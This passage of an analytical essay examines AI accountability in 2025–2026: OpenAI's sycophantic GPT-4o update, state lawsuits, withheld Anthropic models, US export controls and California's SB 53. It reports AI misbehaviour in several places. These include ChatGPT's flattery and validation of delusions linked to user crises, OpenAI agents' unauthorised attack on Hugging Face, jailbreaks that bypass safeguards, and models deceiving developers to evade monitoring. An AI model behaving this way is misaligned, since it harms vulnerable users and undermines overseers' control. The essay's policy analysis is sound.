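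GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Many users disliked the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a wave of complaints, after which OpenAI apologised and made a "strategic retreat", and GPT-4o stayed available. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users were again protesting its removal in February 2026. Measured approval therefore still influenced which models OpenAI offered after the company had promised to rely on it less, though this time users openly asked for a model whose faults OpenAI had publicised.

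OpenAI also kept usage as a goal. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. OpenAI argues that people return to a product because it is useful, which is often true. But a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it does make frequent use a doubtful sign that a model is good for someone.

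### What OpenAI explained and what it left out

In its first account, OpenAI did little more than admit that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, called this account "relatively thin", and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it "paper thin". Willison was delighted with the second account, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service outage.

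The second account was unusually useful because OpenAI named the evidence it had overruled and explained why. Readers could therefore disagree with the decision itself, which they cannot do when a company publishes only a model's scores. Users could also check the problem by asking ChatGPT about a terrible idea, whereas nobody can safely test a threshold for biological weapons that way. OpenAI could restore the old version in a day, so it could largely repair the mistake before admitting it, and the admission gave attackers nothing useful.

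The public saw only part of the harm, because users could post absurd compliments online, while delusions developed over weeks in private conversations. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update lasted only a few days and can't be blamed for all of these cases. Adam Raine, a California teenager, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the update, and died in April.

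OpenAI explained the release by saying that users had liked the model. It listed "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests measure, but did not mention that users had also been more likely to return to HH each day, as four employees told the New York Times. That fact changes the meaning of the decision and weakens OpenAI's first proposed remedy, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If the company measured satisfaction by whether people came back, HH would have passed that test too.

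The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the testers' warning then looks much more specific than the vague feeling OpenAI described.

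OpenAI didn't say how many testers had doubts, how large the lead in the A/B test was, or who made the final decision. It wrote that "we" decided, which acknowledges shared responsibility but doesn't identify anyone to question about it.

### The state lawsuits

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, demanding records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged, as Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a lawyer's commentary from The Innovation Attorney, traces the demand about sycophancy to the April 2025 update.

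Florida had already sued on 1 June. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025 and "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". It also alleges that Altman personally chose which features to release. OpenAI describes the sycophancy as accidental. The reporting supports an account between these two, because OpenAI didn't intend to build a flattering model and withdrew the update quickly, but it had chosen that version partly because people returned to it more often.

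According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that GPT-4o's responses had become skewed. A company that admits a mistake in detail may therefore be supplying evidence against itself, which gives other companies a reason to publish less.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so people would trust it and use it longer, and misled consumers about the dangers, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. Arizona is challenging the chatbot's design as well as its marketing, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. Iowa focuses on missing warnings and restrictions, especially for minors,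 and cites private suits by parents, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026).

The states are suing over the kind of behaviour that the April update made worse, but it is unclear whether they rely on the update. Neither Xinhua nor Carolino (2026), in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, mentions the update when summarising the claims. OpenAI replies that it has built industry-leading protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

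Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman when she announced her suit. He had recently told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to choose, and she said the attorneys general refused to accept that. Their suits seek penalties, damages and orders to change ChatGPT, so a court could impose the consequences that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. But the suits rest largely on consumer protection law, under which a judge may decide whether OpenAI deceived its users without deciding how much weight the company should give users' approval when it releases a model.

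## Models held back by companies and by the US government

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, but if hackers used a released model to break into hospitals and banks, withdrawing it would not undo the attacks. In 2026 Anthropic, and then the US government, kept several models from the public or limited them to selected organisations. Each had to decide what would make wider release safe enough, and neither published a test that outsiders could apply.

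### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was to give the software industry time to prepare, and that the restriction sounded necessary to him. Anthropic still published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't selling. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic announced no plan for a commercial release.

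About 50 organisations received access through Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Most of these choices make sense, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects everyone who uses it. But access also let partners check their own systems first, and a small regional bank has as much to fear from hackers as JPMorganChase does.

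Anthropic limited access to vetted partners doing defensive work. According to *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the system card, it used classifiers to watch for misuse but didn't block the partners' requests. An organisation outside the project could learn that Anthropic had vetted the partners, but not how it had ranked them against everyone else.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, each of which had to meet the company's requirements. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. On 1 June the European Commission had confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

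In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 blocks more requests than Mythos 5, so wider release seems to have depended on Anthropic's safeguards rather than on whether software makers had finished their repairs.

These release criteria fail in different ways. Suppose software makers had repaired 9,000 of the 10,000 flaws before Anthropic released the model. Someone who got past the model's safeguards could then exploit the other 1,000, plus any new ones the model found. If Anthropic relied on the safeguards alone, the same person could exploit all 10,000. Waiting for repairs is safer in this respect, but it keeps a useful model from millions of people until the slowest software makers finish.

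Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's safeguards, unrelated to hacking, silently switched some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, and it agreed to make the switch visible after researchers complained.

Holding a model back from the public doesn't stop the company from using it. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which it had no plans to offer outside the company but used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model prevents misuse by outsiders, but it does much less to prevent the model itself from taking unauthorised actions, which was the problem in the Hugging Face break-in.

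### "Satisfied" by January

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive disclosed further delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a release. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also described a delay to training.

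The confusion probably arose because Anthropic had slowed down at several points. It had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, and limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Better classifiers would help prevent misuse by outsiders, whereas limiting employees' use reduces the damage a misaligned model could do inside the company.

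Amodei wrote that Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic has apparently not published a measurable criterion for this, and reports of the essay quote no test, score or error rate that would determine whether progress was satisfactory. He also wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". That implies that Anthropic has a standard, or at least a sense of one, but an outsider can't tell how far the classifiers fell short of it.

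Anthropic can measure this kind of progress, since it had published how many hours testers spent attacking an earlier classifier. It could have announced in November that it would resume releases once testers had spent 2,000 hours on the new classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If they then found one after 1,500 hours and Anthropic resumed anyway, the public would know that it had changed its mind. Without such a threshold, the public will not learn why Anthropic was satisfied if it begins pretraining in January.

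An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, was stricter on this point. Developers would pause work on a model that failed tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz made the related objection that Anthropic's rewritten safety framework commits the company to making a good argument for releasing a model, but also lets it decide whether the argument is good.

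In Anthropic's defense, no law required the delay, and Anthropic lost time to its competitors by waiting. A pass mark chosen in November might also be wrong by January. Anthropic had already had to abandon one virology test as uninformative because an older model had passed it. But a company can publish a pass mark and explain any later change.

Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". These outsiders could check the company's decision in January, but they can judge whether Anthropic met its standard only if it wrote one down. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding in September that, in the company's system cards and risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier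 model to train future ones, which is another setting that somebody had to choose.

### The executive order of 2 June

The US government's involvement grew out of Anthropic's April announcement. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on how officials would examine models with strong cyber abilities. Officials had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret government networks, would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

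A developer could ask the government whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides would choose together. The public may have to wait much longer than 30 days, because the period ends with release to partners. For example, if officials receive a model on 1 September and use the whole period, partners receive it on 1 October, and everyone else receives it when the developer decides that the partners have had enough time. Many accounts, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describe the arrangement as access before public release.

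The 30-day period came out of a negotiation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that Trump had walked away from that draft. A longer period gives testers more chance to find a dangerous ability, but it also delays the developer's revenue and hospitals' and banks' access to a defensive tool. The final number looks more like a compromise between these interests than an estimate of how long testing takes.

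The government's threshold also covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, even though the companies' frameworks treat both as dangers. This choice about what to protect first is in the published text, so anyone can object to it, but the threshold itself is classified.

The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, and the White House added on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. But hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that because the benchmark is classified, a company can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part. Taking part also gives the company a say in which organisations get early access, which it might want for commercial reasons. hightechir acknowledges that the framework could become irrelevant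 if nothing forces companies to use it.

### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, which ended access for Americans too, possibly because an online service can't easily check every user's nationality.

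According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards. Transformer objected that the decision rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, and that the government was using export law for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Officials had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and framework that Trump had ordered, so in June there may have been no threshold to apply.

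Amazon's report exposed the weakness of relying on safeguards for public release. A user who gets past Fable 5's safeguards can use abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. The government may therefore have had a sound reason to act quickly. But every safeguard fails sometimes, and the government didn't say how serious or repeatable a failure has to be before it removes a model from the market.

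On 26 June Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. Anthropic wrote in its notices, collected on the page for its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that it had restored access "following the US government's approval", but it gave no test result. By 1 July it had restored both models. Fortune reported in August that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, so the company presumably knew what officials wanted fixed.

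On the day that Commerce cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. It had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". On 8 July, after the public had waited 12 days, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

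Many technology companies had supported the administration because it promised to leave AI alone. By late June, some in the industry longed for the regulation of the Biden years, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Companies can plan for a published rule even if they dislike it.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because after 12 June every company knew what might happen if it refused a request. In a later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists what remained unknown in October: which models the framework covers, who has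 access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Commerce used legal powers against Anthropic's models and then approved their return, which is very close to suspending and restoring a licence. OpenAI confirmed only that officials had asked it to limit the release. Conner infers the threat from the timing. That inference is reasonable because the request came two weeks after the export controls, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without the controls.

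Conner's politics might make him quick to see an abuse of power by this administration. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, had reached the same conclusion on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). When Trump signed the order, the paper's writer had predicted that the voluntary programme would really be a system of preapproval.

A normal licensing system also has a standard that officials must follow. If an agency refuses a pilot a licence because of poor eyesight, the pilot can look up the requirement and ask for another eye test. Neither Anthropic's customers nor the public could do anything similar in June. A writer in Just Security nevertheless saw the planned benchmark as a sturdy foundation because it could measure when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The writer wanted the government to make the review binding. Another article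 in Just Security called key elements of the process "undefined or inscrutable".

In July, HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) noted that the government had not released the framework's procedures, standards or definitions. On 4 August, officials reviewed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not make it public. Fortune quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to governing such important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

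### The September accord

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. A government task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed deadlines with the six companies on 3 December.

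By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) reports these details in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* and adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

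The deadlines make some of the commitments checkable, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They are much less help in judging how strict the controls will be, because each company sets its own minimum standards, which aren't due until a month after it hires the auditor. An auditor could usefully begin by criticising a draft standard. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own standard will give a good report to a company that follows a weak one.

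### What changed when the state decided

| What was held back | Who decided | Public condition for going ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Time for the software industry to prepare | More partners in June, and a public model with stronger safeguards |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Commerce | None | Partial return on 26 June, both restored by 1 July |
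| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | None | Cleared for broad launch on 8 July |
| New Anthropic models, autumn | Anthropic | Better misuse classifiers | Pause announced on 30 November, no end date |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic | "Satisfied" with progress | Earliest start in January |

The government took over decisions that Anthropic had been making, which is a handoff in Mulligan and Nissenbaum's sense. The function seems the same, to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it. The mode of action changed, because Anthropic had declined to sell a model, whereas Commerce made it unlawful to supply one. The values changed too. Anthropic had sorted users by whether it had vetted them, while the government sorted them by nationality. A ban on foreigners treats a hospital in Canada as a greater risk than an unvetted American.

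The government told the public less than Anthropic did. Anthropic had published its reason for restricting Mythos Preview and a long account of the model's abilities, but no measurable condition for releasing it. The Commerce Department removed two models from the market without publishing even a general standard.

Like the Census Bureau, the officials who restrict AI models answer to Congress and the courts. Several senators wrote to the administration for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. But they can't judge whether officials applied a standard correctly without knowing what it is. Going to court is also hard, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking who outside the companies would have standing to sue. Vagle (2026)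 argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of model weights should carry free-speech protections, whether or not weights count as speech.

### The case for secrecy

The administration hasn't given a clear reason for withholding the framework. Fortune could not establish whether officials were protecting national security or avoiding comments from outside experts. Officials could still make reasonable arguments for withholding it.

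The best reason for secrecy is security. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models on them, and the scores would stop meaning much. OpenAI had to build a new test for Astra for a similar reason. A foreign government could also learn from a detailed threshold which attacks American officials worry about most. These are good reasons to classify the questions and some of the results, but not the whole standard. A driving examiner keeps the route secret but tells learners what counts as a fail. The NSA could likewise say that a model is covered if it can break into a fully updated browser without human help. It could also publish who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal.

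Secrecy may also help officials bargain. Companies may offer more if they don't know the minimum, because knowing it would tempt them to do only that. They may also speak more freely about their weaknesses in private. But officials showed the framework to the companies, who now know more about it than the public that officials were protecting. Private bargaining also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials approving one company's model and blocking a rival's, or giving one political party early access before an election. He has no evidence that either has happened, but his point is that nobody outside could tell. Suspicion comes easily when the same administration is fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract. If an administration had acted purely for safety, a published standard would help it by letting it show that it had followed the standard.

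The argument that best fits the events of June is that officials had to act quickly. Writing a formal rule can take a year or more, and officials who had just heard about a dangerous jailbreak couldn't wait for public comments, so they could reasonably act first and explain later. That argument applies much better to the 19 days from 12 June to 1 July than to the months since. Officials had completed the framework by early August, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

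## California's law on frontier AI: who is covered and what must be published

Federal officials kept their threshold for dangerous models secret, but California put one in a public statute that elected legislators voted for. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But by the end of 2026 it was clear that some of the most capable models fell below the threshold, and that a company could often defend itself by pointing to the wording of its own framework.

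### How the law defines a frontier model

An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Developers commonly estimate the total for a training run as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four to correct the model afterwards. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are included in the calculation.

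Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The total is

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

which is just under the line. With 34 trillion tokens it would be 1.02 × 10^26, just over. The second model has read 3 percent more text and is hardly more dangerous, though any cut-off separates cases that are nearly the same. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The first model would therefore become a frontier model if the company spent another 2 × 10^24 operations on it, about 2 percent of the original run.

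The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. California's legislature used it in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties but uses the same figure.

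An operation count is practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on a test for danger. The threshold also spares universities and small companies from paperwork about harmless models. But it measures how much calculation went into a model instead of what the model can do, so the legislature accepted missing some dangerous models in exchange for a simple rule.

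People could argue about the bill before the vote. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among its supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents. The committee also noted that amendments had appeared only late the week before, so some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This threshold measures ability to pay. The heavier duties would not apply to a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no products, however dangerous its model.

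### Most Claude models fell below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, which put them outside the definition. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. Many had used considerably less, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which also states that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

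Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer, since a company needs to have trained, or begun to train, only one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded it and that several Opus models didn't. But many of the law's duties apply only to models above the threshold. For a Claude model below it, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report, apply its framework or report incidents the model causes. The company has published system cards voluntarily, so readers have lost little so far. A less open company could lawfully release an equally capable model without publishing anything about it.

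Outsiders also can't tell which models the law covers. AI companies generally keep their training figures secret, and SB 53 doesn't require them to disclose any. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that people outside the company had generally overestimated how much computing power was used to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anyone relying on those estimates would have thought the law covered models that it didn't. A published cut-off is much less useful when only the company knows whether a model exceeds it.

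The problem is likely to grow. Suppose a model able to break into hardened systems takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train this year. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient, a company could build an equally dangerous model next year with 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would not cover it. The law would have become weaker without anyone amending it. McCandlish expects algorithms to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research.

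Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish believes this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden rivals, although outsiders can't check the comparison. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

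Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed as a basis for self-imposed limits by companies. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms lower it, as do more chips, so a limit based on loss would cover an efficient model that a limit on computing power misses. But developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, in which models gain much of their ability to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore end up with very different abilities.

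The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25. A model with 500 billion parameters would pass it after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens, a tenth of the text it would need to pass California's threshold. Above 10^25, the EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but the developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a less heavily trained model if it is capable enough. In California, the threshold alone determines whether a model is covered. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can change them.

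### What developers have to disclose

| Duty under SB 53 | Which developers | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large | The public |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Large | The public |
| Publish a transparency report by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is released | All, with more detail from large ones | The public |
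| Summarise catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger | All | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| Protect certain employees who report dangers | All, with an anonymous internal channel at large ones | The company or public authorities |

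The basic transparency report contains little about safety. It covers a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company with $400 million in revenue would not count as large, so it could publish its report without disclosing whether it had tested the model for help with weapons.

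SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses much larger harms, starting at thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A framework with that threshold could leave out an attack that kills 200 people, which California would count as a catastrophe.

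SB 53 doesn't specify a probability, though. Each company still decides how likely a catastrophe has to be before it adds safeguards, and the law requires only that the company's framework describe its approach. The value judgment about severity is therefore public, but a company may leave its own judgment about probability unstated.

Before publishing a document, a developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare the two versions, though ordinary readers can't. The trade secret exemption covers material that is only commercially sensitive, and commercial sensitivity was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's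 assessment.

The protection for whistleblowers is also narrow. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The main provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that a safeguard is off may not qualify, and neither may the contractors who talked to Claude during the eleven months when its biological classifiers weren't running on their platforms. California's general employment law, which protects employees who report breaches of the law, may cover part of this gap.

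### What a breach costs

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, so people harmed by a model can't sue under the law.

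A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.005 percent for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If delaying a model by a week would cost the latter $50 million, the fine alone gives it little reason to wait. Bad publicity and an official finding that it broke a safety promise might matter more.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model can owe up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million.

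### Disclosure in Europe and New York

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also lets developers set their own thresholds, but it restricts them in ways that SB 53 does not. As METR quotes the code, a company's risk tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, which depends on attacks on "many" hardened systems, would be hard to defend as measurable. Astra has also reached that threshold, and the Preparedness Framework has no higher one. To follow the code, a company in this position would have to decide what more dangerous ability to watch for.

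Under the code, companies send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The office can read details that would help an attacker or a competitor if published, so it can examine a company's argument more closely than any outsider in California can. But the public has to trust the office to read the documents carefully and object when something is wrong. California's system gives journalists and advocacy groups documents to check, although the companies edit them first.

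New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). It also has the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws.

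New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with a new state office by the day the law takes effect. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027.

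The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for letting companies revise their tests, but a weaker one for defining a frontier model by a fixed amount of training compute, since better algorithms are making that threshold outdated. New York copied the threshold before Anthropic published its figures, so a company can now stay below it in both states by training one efficient model.

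### The first year

The main published study of how to put SB 53 into practice is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes the law as a way to limit both the risk of entrenching bad rules by acting too early and the risk of leaving people unprotected by waiting. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence and gives officials some ways to check it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but think California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also consider basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

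Some of the study's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports. They know the system well but aren't independent of it.

The law's first year was disappointing by the study's own standard, which is whether the law produces evidence. The most prominent incident of 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the state said it didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack lasted two days but injured nobody, so it could go unreported.

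McCandlish says instead that the incident was left out because the law relies on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Both explanations could be right. If the agents' models were below the threshold, SB 53 didn't apply to them. If they were above it, the harm may still have been too small to qualify, and a lower threshold wouldn't change that. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

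OpenAI did tell European officials about the attack. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's law required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

Nobody outside the state government knows how many reports California received in 2026, because its first public summary isn't due until 2027. In November, Newsom's administration had already proposed that the state set baseline safety standards itself, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The administration probably didn't think that publishing companies' own standards was enough.

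### Whether OpenAI broke its own framework

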